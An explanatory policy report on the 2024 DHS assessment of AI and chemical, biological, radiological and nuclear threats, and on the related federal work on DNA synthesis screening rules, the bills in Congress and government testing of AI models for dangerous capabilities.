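# The DHS report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the federal biosecurity work around it

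## What the executive order assigned, and what the DHS report said

The DHS report on AI and weapons of mass destruction is a 24-page assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent to President Joe Biden in April 2024 and published that June. It covers how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and how AI might help to detect or counter them. Biden had asked for the report in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which he signed on 30 October 2023. In the same order, he assigned related tasks to other agencies, including a framework for checking orders of DNA, tests for AI models, and advice on protecting critical infrastructure.

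Biology was the main worry. Soon after the signing, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described two risks. Chatbots might help a malicious person gather information and plan. Biological design tools, which predict or engineer molecules, might help someone design a toxin or a pathogen, or alter a DNA sequence slightly so that a supplier's safety check misses it. Researchers also use these tools to develop drugs and vaccines, which complicates the problem. Biden's order included the concern in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could, among other dangers, make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain CBRN weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

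Biden assigned the assessment to DHS, which gave it to its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (the CWMD Office). Congress created the office in December 2018, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who led it, told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that it does everything "left of boom", meaning the prevention, detection and training that come before an attack. It equips and trains other parts of DHS, such as the Coast Guard and the Secret Service, and provides radiological and nuclear detection technology in 15 major cities. After an incident, the FBI or the Energy Department takes over. So the office's expertise was in weapons and detectors, and it usually served police officers and border agents rather than AI companies.

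### The division of work

The table lists the six provisions of the order that are relevant here. OSTP is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.

| Section | Lead | Agencies and others to consult | Deadline | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4(a)(i) | DHS | Energy Department, OSTP; outside experts | 180 days: 27 April 2024 | Report to the President on AI and CBRN threats |
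| 4.4(a)(ii) | Defense Department | National security adviser, OSTP | 120 days to sign a contract: 27 February 2024 | National Academies study of AI and biosecurity |
| 4.4(b) | OSTP, with NIST on technical standards | State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Health, Energy, DHS, Director of National Intelligence | 180 days: 27 April 2024 | Framework for screening orders of synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA made to order) |
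| 4.1(a) | Commerce Department, through NIST | Energy Department, DHS | 270 days: 26 July 2024 | Guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming (deliberate probing for dangerous behaviour) |
| 4.1(b) | Energy Department | Other agencies responsible for critical infrastructure; AI laboratories, academia, outside evaluators | 270 days: 26 July 2024 | Plan for tools and testbeds to evaluate models for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats |
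| 4.3(a)(v) | DHS | No agencies | No deadline | Advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure |

Axios' *AI executive order hits 6-month mark* (2024) also gives 27 April as the deadline for the DHS report. The schedule was odd because DHS had to report on the danger from AI models by then, but NIST and the Energy Department had until 26 July, 90 days later, to deliver the means of measuring it. Biden told DHS to consult the Energy Department, so the CWMD Office could have learned about early testing work informally, but it could not count on having finished tools.

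The DHS report also could not draw on the study by the National Academies, the private nonprofit bodies that advise the government on science. Biden's executive order set a deadline for contracting the study but not for completing it. According to CSET, committee meetings began in June 2024. By then, the DHS report was already at the White House.

OSTP's framework and the DHS report were due on the same day. OSTP and DHS each had to consult the other, so they could trade drafts, but neither could start from the other's finished work. The White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) that the framework "complements" the DHS report, which is a fair description because separate teams wrote the two documents at the same time.

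### How the CWMD Office made the report

Callahan told Washington AI Network that the office had talked to every major developer of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), as well as allies abroad, trade associations, think tanks and academics. It then discussed its findings with the rest of the government "pretty extensively and repeatedly". The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the office also consulted the Energy Department and third-party model evaluators. Biden had asked DHS to bring in such experts "to evaluate AI model capabilities", but Callahan described no experiments on models. So the report's view of what AI could do seems to rest on expert opinion, some of it from the companies that make the models.

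Biden had asked about all four kinds of weapon, but the office focused its report mainly on chemical and biological ones. Callahan gave two reasons in FedScoop's *DHS official*, an interview from May 2024. The first was that chemical formulas and biological "recipes" are widely available on the open internet, where AI models can absorb them, while nuclear research is often kept on closed or classified networks. The second was that the Energy Department was preparing a separate, classified report on nuclear threats, so DHS left that subject to it. She meant that AI had got further with chemistry and biology, not that a chemical attack would be worse than a nuclear one.

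The CWMD Office finished in late April, and DHS (2024) announced on 29 April that it had submitted the report. At first the public got a fact sheet and selected portions, as MeriTalk reported at the time. Callahan said in May that the President's advisers had recommended releasing the rest. Sources disagree about when the rest was released. MeriTalk's later story gives Friday 21 June 2024, while Bloomberg Government, which was first to see the document, gives Monday 24 June in *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Clements (2024), in *The New CBRN Paradigm*, an article for a Defense Department information centre, cites a file with two dates in its name, 26 April and 20 June. The first suggests that the office finished a day before its deadline, and the second fits a 21 June release better.

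### What the office found

Clements counts six findings, each with several recommendations. The account of them here comes from press coverage and from Callahan's interviews.

The office's central finding was that wide availability of advanced AI may give hostile actors an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", according to a passage quoted by Bloomberg Government. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) explains that public AI tools could make it easier to learn how a chemical or biological weapon is composed, developed and delivered. An attacker would still need a laboratory, but the office pointed to "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, as a way to get around this, perhaps anonymously.

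However, the office found that some chemical and biological models at the time failed often, produced made-up results or relied on doubtful data, according to Axios' *DHS*, though it expected accuracy to improve. The office also saw many defensive uses for AI: spotting signs of an attack early, tracing an agent to its source, monitoring compliance with weapons treaties, and designing vaccines and protective equipment.

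*US DHS Warns of AI-Fueled Chemical and Biological Threats* (Riotta, 2024) quotes the office as writing that the federal government "currently does not have an overarching legal or regulatory framework" for AI. Authority was spread across agencies, which made it harder to share information and left developers facing several approaches at once. Export controls did not account for harmful genetic sequences designed with AI. The office also found weaknesses in the older rules on biological and chemical security, and thought that AI could make dangerous research outcomes, including accidental ones, more likely.

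The biological part of that gap remained at least two years after the report. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme that covers only certain pathogens and toxins.

AI developers were handling CBRN risks in different ways. Some had hired chemists and biologists, Callahan said, some relied on their ordinary safety teams, and some asked the government to come and look. "They're not quite sure exactly how to do that job," she told FedScoop. The leading companies had all made voluntary safety commitments to Biden in 2023.

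### What it recommended

The most concrete proposals concern data. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that the office wanted criteria for keeping some sensitive chemical and biological data, such as sequences linked to toxicity or the ability to cause disease, out of public databases that AI could train on. Callahan acknowledged that information already on the open internet would be very hard to protect. Specialist databases that require a subscription would be easier to protect, because their owners could apply "know your customer" checks, which banks use to verify their clients' identities, before granting access. The office proposed similar checks for high-risk software and services, including biological design tools.

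For chatbots, the office wanted the government to write evaluation standards, meaning sets of questions to put to a model, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop remarked that it was not clear what this would involve. Such standards are hard to specify because a precise list of the answers that are too dangerous would itself show readers which information matters. Callahan seems to have seen this problem, since she wanted government experts to package their knowledge in unclassified form without producing "a specific recipe or a laundry list". She expected the new AI Safety Institute at NIST to pass that guidance on to developers. She said DHS did not recommend that the government red-team private models, and that companies would test their own against benchmarks the government had helped to write. The office also called for a standard framework under which outside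 parties would test models before release and developers would report hazards afterwards.

Accounts conflict on what the DHS report said about model weights, the numbers that determine a trained model's output. Anyone who has the weights can run or modify the model. Riotta reports that DHS encouraged developers of biological and chemical models to release weights and source code voluntarily. Nextgov and FedScoop both quote the phrase "granular release practices", which suggests releasing some material and withholding the rest. The report more likely recommended this selective approach. MeriTalk reports that the report also recommended guardrails against the theft or leakage of sensitive weights, and Callahan told FedScoop that publishing weights might help defenders but might also "reveal more information".

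Safe-harbour reporting would let people tell the government about a possible threat without fear of civil or criminal action. In an interview with Nover for *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Callahan gave the examples of a laboratory worker or salesperson who notices something suspicious and a researcher who accidentally creates a new threat. She added that this protection "may need regulation", which makes it an exception among the proposals.

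The report's recommendations were not binding. DHS told Nextgov that the CWMD Office would look for ways to carry them out through existing federal coordination groups and White House efforts, and would build AI into its own threat assessments.

### Standards first, regulation later

ABC News covered the April excerpts under the headline *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024). But Callahan told Washington AI Network in July 2024 that "AI has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier," and she said in more than one interview that working on the report had left her less worried. The two positions are compatible because the office's warnings were about what AI could do in the future. She estimated that the danger of a computer design becoming a physical weapon was three to five years away. Javed Ali, a former counterterrorism official at the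 National Security Council, similarly told Barr that AI would probably help more with research and theoretical design than with manufacture.

Her statement was a judgement from mid-2024, and it soon became dated. In the FedScoop interview, she relayed a comparison of ChatGPT to an undergraduate biology student on one's shoulder, with a graduate student expected next. By spring 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was reporting that AI coding agents had matured in ways that lower barriers to computational biology.

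Callahan used the "not yet" as a reason to act early, through standards rather than law. She said regulation is reactive and probably addresses yesterday's problem. Existing laws on export control, foreign investment, intellectual property and technology transfer already offered several ways to act against misuse, and a company that broke its voluntary commitments might face civil penalties. Officials should go to Congress only after they had found gaps in those laws. She told Nover that the office was not seeking new powers or rules "in the first instance".

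She drew on her experience of online advertising in the early 2000s. Companies had promised to regulate themselves and meant well, but nobody gave them a common baseline, so each applied the promises in its own way, which led to a race to the bottom. For AI, she wanted the baseline written early. Her example is a good argument for standards but a weaker one for voluntary standards, because the advertising scheme, by her own account in the same interview, lacked any real enforcement mechanism, and the approach she preferred for AI had little more enforcement. When FedScoop asked what would happen with companies or countries that did not want to cooperate, she said that everyone had to work together and that there was an appetite for doing so.

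Read literally, the President's request was only partly met. Biden had asked for recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of risky models, and the "or" allowed DHS to choose oversight over regulation. But he had also asked for "requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails", and the report offered guidance that developers may ignore. Callahan said that both the President and Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, doubted that regulating AI would work, so the CWMD Office may have understood what the President wanted better than the order's wording suggests. She did not oppose all rules, and told Nover that it would be "great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a set of federal security rules for chemical plants that was not then in force.

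### The National Academies study

The study that Biden assigned to the Defense Department appeared in March 2025, nearly a year after the DHS report. President Donald Trump had already rescinded the order that called for both on 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Biden asked DHS which models were dangerous and how the government should oversee them. He asked the National Academies to assess how AI could raise or lower biological risk, and the implications of using the government's own biological data to train models. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) focuses on tools trained on biological data and on infectious agents that could cause an epidemic, and leaves out general chatbots. It reviews what those tools could technically do, whereas DHS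 had gathered opinions about risk. It draws on published research and expert meetings, uses no classified information, and states that it is not a threat assessment.

Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, summarises the committee's findings on what AI tools could do in early 2025. They could design toxins, though the harm would probably stay local. They might model a few specific traits linked to virulence, but scarce data and the complexity of biology limited their use for making existing pathogens more dangerous. No available tool could design a completely new virus, and the committee knew of no datasets that could train one to do so.

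These findings are consistent with Callahan's "not yet", but they cannot confirm it. She was speaking about AI in general, and much of DHS's concern was about chatbots that explain known methods to beginners, which the committee left out of its study.

The CWMD Office and the committee both recognized that a biological model's capabilities depend on its training data, but the office wanted to shield the most sensitive data, while the committee mostly wanted more data. The committee urged federal agencies to fund large, well-curated biological datasets and make them public, because good data were scarce and the country's scientific position depended on them. As a safeguard, it proposed an "if-then" strategy, in which the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute would watch for particular datasets and capabilities and reassess the risk when one appeared. For example, if somebody published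 data that clearly linked viral sequences to virulence, officials would test whether models could use the data to predict or design virulence. The two policies can coexist, since DHS wanted exceptions to the kind of general rule the committee favored. But somebody would have to decide which datasets to exempt, and the committee thought it very difficult to tell in advance which pieces of basic research need protecting.

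Callahan and the National Academies committee agreed most firmly about the physical work of making a weapon. Callahan called this step a "chokepoint" that remained hard, and the committee found that AI tools did not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a living agent. An attacker with a design still needs the DNA, so the committee treated the screening of DNA orders as an important checkpoint. It also warned that AI tools could already design toxins that might evade this screening.

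## Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Laboratories often order DNA or RNA from a specialist company, and some now print it on a benchtop machine. Screening means that a supplier checks the sequence and the customer before shipping an order. It helps against the misuse of AI because an attacker needs the material wherever the design came from. The supplier can still check the order if a chatbot's safeguards fail or the customer uses a model that never had any.

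*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) argues that synthesis is still the key chokepoint for stopping misuse. It cites a review in which Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, evaluated more than 200 other physical chokepoints and decided to put more effort into synthesis.

The idea of screening DNA orders is much older than the worry about chatbots. In 2002, scientists in New York made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and over the following years a growing number of companies voluntarily checked their orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a history by three RAND researchers (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published voluntary guidance in 2010 and broadened it in October 2023. Biden's order, signed the same month, added a condition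 on research funding.

Epstein and colleagues describe sceptics who consider screening largely for show, because funders and universities already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. That is a reasonable point about supervised researchers, but fears about AI mostly concern people whom no institution supervises.

### How an order passed through the 2024 framework

OSTP published the screening framework on 29 April 2024 and revised it that September. A supplier that followed it first compared the order's sequence with those of pathogens and toxins that the government already regulates. Any match counted as a "sequence of concern". The minimum length was 200 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA), and the supplier had to check each 200-nucleotide window of a longer order, according to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). From 13 October 2026,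 the minimum would have fallen to 50. Suppliers would also have had to look for sequences that were not on the government's lists but were known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains.

HHS set a screening threshold of 200 nucleotides in 2010 and lowered it to 50 in its October 2023 guidance. OSTP's first stage used 200, so it was looser than the voluntary guidance it built on. Screening shorter sequences carries a higher risk of false alarms, which may be why OSTP gave suppliers two and a half years to move to 50.

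Suppliers could choose their own screening software. In September 2024, after feedback from the field, OSTP also let them exempt sequences that count as "of concern" but pose no known risk. Epstein and colleagues see this as a significant change because HHS had always included every sequence unique to a regulated organism.

Suppliers also had to check the identity of everyone who placed an order and, if the order contained a sequence of concern, confirm that the customer had a legitimate use for it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, makers of benchtop machines had to vet both the buyer and the buyer's institution, and track any transfer of a machine. Companies were to report suspicious orders to the FBI and, the center adds, possible export violations to the Commerce Department and cyber incidents to DHS's cybersecurity agency. They had to keep their screening records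 for at least three years.

The government had no formal method for verifying any of this and relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Under the September revision, someone with authority in the company signed the attestation, updated it by 1 January each year and promised to tell customers if the company stopped following the framework (OSTP, 2024). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drafted a template, though suppliers could attest in other ways. The Johns Hopkins centre kept a public list of companies that had attested, so researchers could see where they could buy.

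Agencies that fund the life sciences had to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The legal duty therefore fell on the buyer, and a supplier with no federally funded customers did not have to comply. There are no official figures on how many customers lack federal funding, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of the US customer base is federally funded. Biden's order made the requirement due by late October 2024, but OSTP's September revision gave researchers until April 2025.

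### Where the framework met the DHS report

DHS announced its report on the day OSTP released the framework. The customer checks and limits on data that the CWMD Office proposed would apply early, when somebody is gathering information or designing a sequence, while OSTP's framework applied later, when somebody places an order. The two sets of measures were closest to each other at what DHS called the "digital-to-physical frontier", where a design becomes physical material.

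The two offices' work overlapped on cloud labs, which had worried the CWMD Office and which OSTP counted among the suppliers that had to screen. It is unclear whether either office got this from the other. The customer checks overlapped as well, but nothing in the biosecurity section of Biden's order provided for database owners and DNA suppliers to warn each other about people they had turned away.

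Biden did plan for DHS, which had assessed the threat, to test one of the main barriers against it every year. In section 4.4(b)(iv) of the order, published in the Federal Register, he told the department to develop a framework for "structured evaluation and stress testing" of the screening systems. It was due on 26 October 2024, 180 days after OSTP's framework. DHS would then have reported every year to the national security adviser, OSTP and the White House pandemic office, with any recommendations for strengthening the checks.

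No public record shows that DHS ever produced this framework. Epstein and colleagues write that it had not done so when Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and their long list of later corrections (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *Correction*) does not change that finding. Biden had not told DHS to publish the framework, so an internal draft may exist. The annual reports were to follow the framework, so they presumably never began.

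According to the same history, NIST also failed to deliver its final specifications in time, but it produced more than DHS did. It worked with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a group of researchers and companies, on ways to verify compliance, and their 2025 report included a draft guide for suppliers. The missing DHS work was a more serious loss, because suppliers were vouching for their own compliance and the stress tests would have let the government check it independently.

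### Eighteen months without a settled rule

The funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order still calls for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, in a passage quoted by EBRC (2025) that repeats Biden's wording from 2023. Trump also asked for a strategy, due that November, to extend screening beyond federally funded research.

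The 90 days ended on 3 August 2025 with no new framework. Sources disagree about which rules applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues say that Trump's order rescinded the 2024 framework, while ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the preparedness office at HHS, said only that agencies would revise or replace it. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were confused. Some thought the 2023 HHS guidance still applied, and others thought OSTP's framework had cancelled it and then stopped applying too.

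On 3 June 2026, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials published a call for mandatory screening and record-keeping of synthetic DNA orders, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to a co-organiser's page, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

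Senator Jon Ossoff quoted that letter when he wrote to OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, on 24 June. Ossoff (2026) pointed out that more than 400 days had passed since Trump's order and that it was "unclear if a revised or new framework has been developed". He asked when the framework would be released, what legal authority OSTP needed from Congress, and which agencies were best placed to oversee the trade. He requested answers by 17 July, and the replacement framework came out in November.

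### The 2026 screening policy

The White House issued the 2026 screening policy on 5 November, 15 months late. It takes full effect in October 2027. Under Biden's schedule, the 50-nucleotide minimum would have applied a year earlier, but with much weaker verification. The comparison below takes its description of the new rules from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published a week after the policy.

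| | 2024 screening framework | 2026 screening policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 200 nucleotides, with 50 planned from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Verification | Suppliers attest to their own compliance | NIST verifies the screening systems and red-teams both screeners and suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Makers vet buyers and track machines | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies |
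| Reporting | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI; suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Penalties | A funding condition, without comparable penalties | Immediate loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, and exposure under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government |
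| Coverage | Buyers with federal life-science funding | The same buyers, including subrecipients |

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by the journal *Science*, describes the change as a voluntary norm becoming a requirement. This slightly understates the 2024 framework, which already had a funding condition, though it had barely taken effect before Trump ordered a replacement. The larger change is in verification, since a supplier can no longer qualify just by stating that it complies. Universities also have much more to lose, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

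Biden assigned NIST to develop technical standards for screening and DHS to stress-test the systems. The 2026 policy gives NIST both jobs, along with responsibility for the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. NTI's account of the policy mentions no role for DHS in the testing. NIST has the relevant expertise, and one agency can keep the standards and the tests consistent. But an agency that tests suppliers against its own list is less likely to notice what the list has missed, and a separate tester at DHS might have helped find those gaps.

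### How well the screening tools agree

NIST cannot certify a screening system until someone decides which sequences it should flag. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, from June 2026, compares four screening systems on 1.1 million sequences, including those of controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives, and ordinary laboratory organisms. The systems agreed on more than 80% of the sequences. The researchers then worked with stakeholders to write a common rule for deciding the rest.

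An earlier NIST test, reported in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, gave higher figures. NIST sent developers a blinded set of sequences, and every tool achieved more than 95% sensitivity (the share of sequences of concern that it flagged) and more than 97% accuracy. The two results do not conflict, because NIST scored each tool separately against the agency's own answers, on a set built from existing recommendations, while the 2026 study counted how often all four systems gave the same result.

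Four systems can also agree on a wrong answer. But NIST traced most of the disagreements in its own test to differences in how developers screened sequences or defined a sequence of concern. An official list should help with the definitions. Mehta and Hopkins would go further and base standards on what a sequence does, because they expect fixed lists to become outdated quickly as AI design tools improve.

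### Private buyers and NIST's budget

The most common criticism of the 2026 policy is that it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The policy says agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no details on how to do this and no enforcement. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the policy overall, made the same complaint to *Science*, according to 王. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that pay for screening also still compete with others that skip it.

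Supporters reply that the funding condition reaches further than it appears to. Most suppliers want federally funded customers, and it may be simpler for them to screen everybody than to run two systems. Esvelt hopes they will screen everybody. Epstein and colleagues, writing before the policy came out, thought that even a rule from the National Institutes of Health alone would bring almost all companies up to standard. Mehta and Hopkins argue that because the US buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply too. They think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

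This argument is convincing for large suppliers with a mixture of customers, but much less so for a small company that sells only to private buyers. The incentive is weakest for such companies, although smaller suppliers need it most. Mehta and Hopkins note that smaller suppliers were still screening inconsistently in 2024, when the major ones commonly screened orders.

The other main criticism is that NIST may not have enough money for the work. It has to write the standards, maintain the list and test the screeners, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the funds. Mehta and Hopkins point out that NIST is not starting from nothing, since it has spent several years developing benchmarks for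 screening tools. However, a permanent testing programme costs much more than a set of benchmarks. A bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 3029, would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening standards from 2026 to 2030, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for older machines. She also sees screening as one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

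### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can require the whole market to screen orders. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. The bill would require every company that sells synthetic nucleic acids or benchtop machines in the US to screen for sequences of concern and verify its customers. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of sequences. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector.

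The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants the sponsors to merge them into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of synthesis machines, whoever the buyer is. The merged law would give Commerce a year to issue binding rules and give NIST clear authority to test screeners, including against sequences designed with AI. A statute would also be harder to undo than the 2026 policy, which is an executive document, like the framework that Trump replaced, and a later president could replace it too.

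Major American DNA suppliers support a law that would require all suppliers to screen orders. They have a commercial reason, because the law would impose the same costs on competitors that do not screen. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also entrench the largest companies, which can afford compliance more easily. To keep costs down for smaller companies, they suggest public NIST standards and a competitive market in outside screening services.

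NTI hopes the legislation will be enacted early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

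## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

Screening can stop somebody from obtaining DNA, but evaluators have to test an AI model itself to find out how much it helped that person beforehand. In Executive Order 14110, Biden assigned the Energy Department to build the testing tools, NIST to write guidance for developers, and DHS to assess the threat and recommend a response.

The order, as published in the Federal Register, required the Energy Department's tools to cover outputs that might pose nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. Biden wanted the tools to handle "near-term extrapolations" of current systems, presumably so that the next model would not make them obsolete. The department also had to develop guardrails to reduce the risks, but it had to carry out its plan only as far as its budget allowed. NIST had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such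 as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to write procedures companies could follow to red-team their own models.

All three bodies therefore had some responsibility for biology. Callahan had left nuclear questions to the Energy Department's classified report, and expected developers to red-team their own models with guidance from the AI Safety Institute at NIST. She told Washington AI Network that the institute had just hired people to work on chemical and biological threats, and that its staff had taken part in the discussions behind the DHS report. So DHS and the institute had a working relationship by mid-2024, although she said it was "still early days" for the guidance.

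Developers had no comparable way to get the nuclear findings. Nobody outside the government can compare the classified report with the DHS report, and a company without cleared staff could not use the classified findings unless somebody wrote an unclassified version.

### The duty to report test results

The DHS report relied on voluntary action, but Biden had already imposed a requirement on developers of large models. He used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and gave the Commerce Department until 28 January 2024 to start requiring regular reports from them. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-teaming. Until NIST finished its guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors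 to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The interim wording did not mention chemical or nuclear weapons.

The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size than a chatbot. Biden also made owners report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about 12 days to reach the general threshold and 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

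These figures were placeholders until Commerce defined better ones. It had to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence, but not DHS, even though DHS was studying the threat. Computing power is a crude measure of biological risk, since a small model trained on carefully chosen data could be more dangerous than a larger one trained on harmless sequences. The CWMD Office was already concerned about which data AI could train on, so it might have had useful advice.

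The rule required a company to disclose the tests it had run, but the interim wording did not require it to run any, and the rule set no level of danger at which the company had to stop. It would still have complemented the DHS approach well, because Commerce would have seen the results of companies' own tests whether or not they wanted to share them. Trump removed the basis for this requirement when he rescinded the order in January 2025. Since then, according to the Congressional Research Service, the federal approach has relied largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations.

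### The October 2024 memorandum

In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. They went further than Callahan had recommended a month earlier, because government staff would examine private models themselves, with the developers' consent.

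In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* of 24 October 2024, Biden clarified which agencies would test AI models for which dangerous capabilities. The table follows the memorandum's text. NNSA is the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear security.

| Subject | Responsible body | Task and deadline |
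|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, unclassified | AI Safety Institute | Voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, by 22 April 2025 |
| Biology and chemistry, classified | Energy Department, DHS and AI Safety Institute | Joint roadmap for future tests by 22 May 2025; Energy Department pilot project by 21 July 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Ability to run rapid tests, classified and unclassified, by 21 February 2025 |
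| Cyber operations | AI Safety Institute (unclassified); National Security Agency (classified) | Institute's tests as for biology and chemistry; agency's testing capability by 21 February 2025 |

The memorandum gave DHS a continuing role that it had lacked under the executive order. DHS experts would advise on whether proposed chemical and biological tests were feasible, supply information about threats, and help other agencies interpret the results. This was a sensible use of the department, because a model's score on biology questions is of little use without someone who understands weapons and can explain what an attacker could do with the answers.

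However, every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office. The three bodies were supposed to submit their roadmap to the national security adviser, who was not required to publish it, so it is unclear whether they finished it.

The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. NNSA was to combine automated tests with an interface for human experts to question a model, and to find a secure way to move companies' models into its facilities. It would test each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more capable. The first evaluations had to be ready within 30 days of NNSA receiving a model. The Energy Department would report to the President at least once a year on what it had found and whether anything needed correcting.

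The Department of Energy welcomed the assignment in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). Its later page, *AI*, describes the same division of labour, with NNSA leading on nuclear and radiological risk and the department coordinating with other agencies on chemical and biological threats.

NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats", according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. NNSA therefore applied to the fund, which pays for federal computer upgrades. The fund's $28.4 million investment began in December 2025, ten months after the memorandum's deadline. The investment also pays for wildfire monitoring and a radiological assessment tool, so only part of it will go towards testing AI.

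### Tests, guidance and a nuclear classifier

In late 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The tests covered biology, among other subjects. In October of that year, the U.S. institute asked for public comment on how to assess chemical and biological AI models and limit their misuse.

The institute's guidance for developers began as a draft called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. SIIA, a software and information trade association with nearly 400 members, commented on the draft in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). In his memorandum, Biden then asked the institute for guidance on measuring a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, and on checking that safeguards work.

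NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", or how much more a person can do with AI than without it. A model can answer a difficult question correctly and still provide little uplift if the user could have found the answer elsewhere or lacks the laboratory skill to use it.

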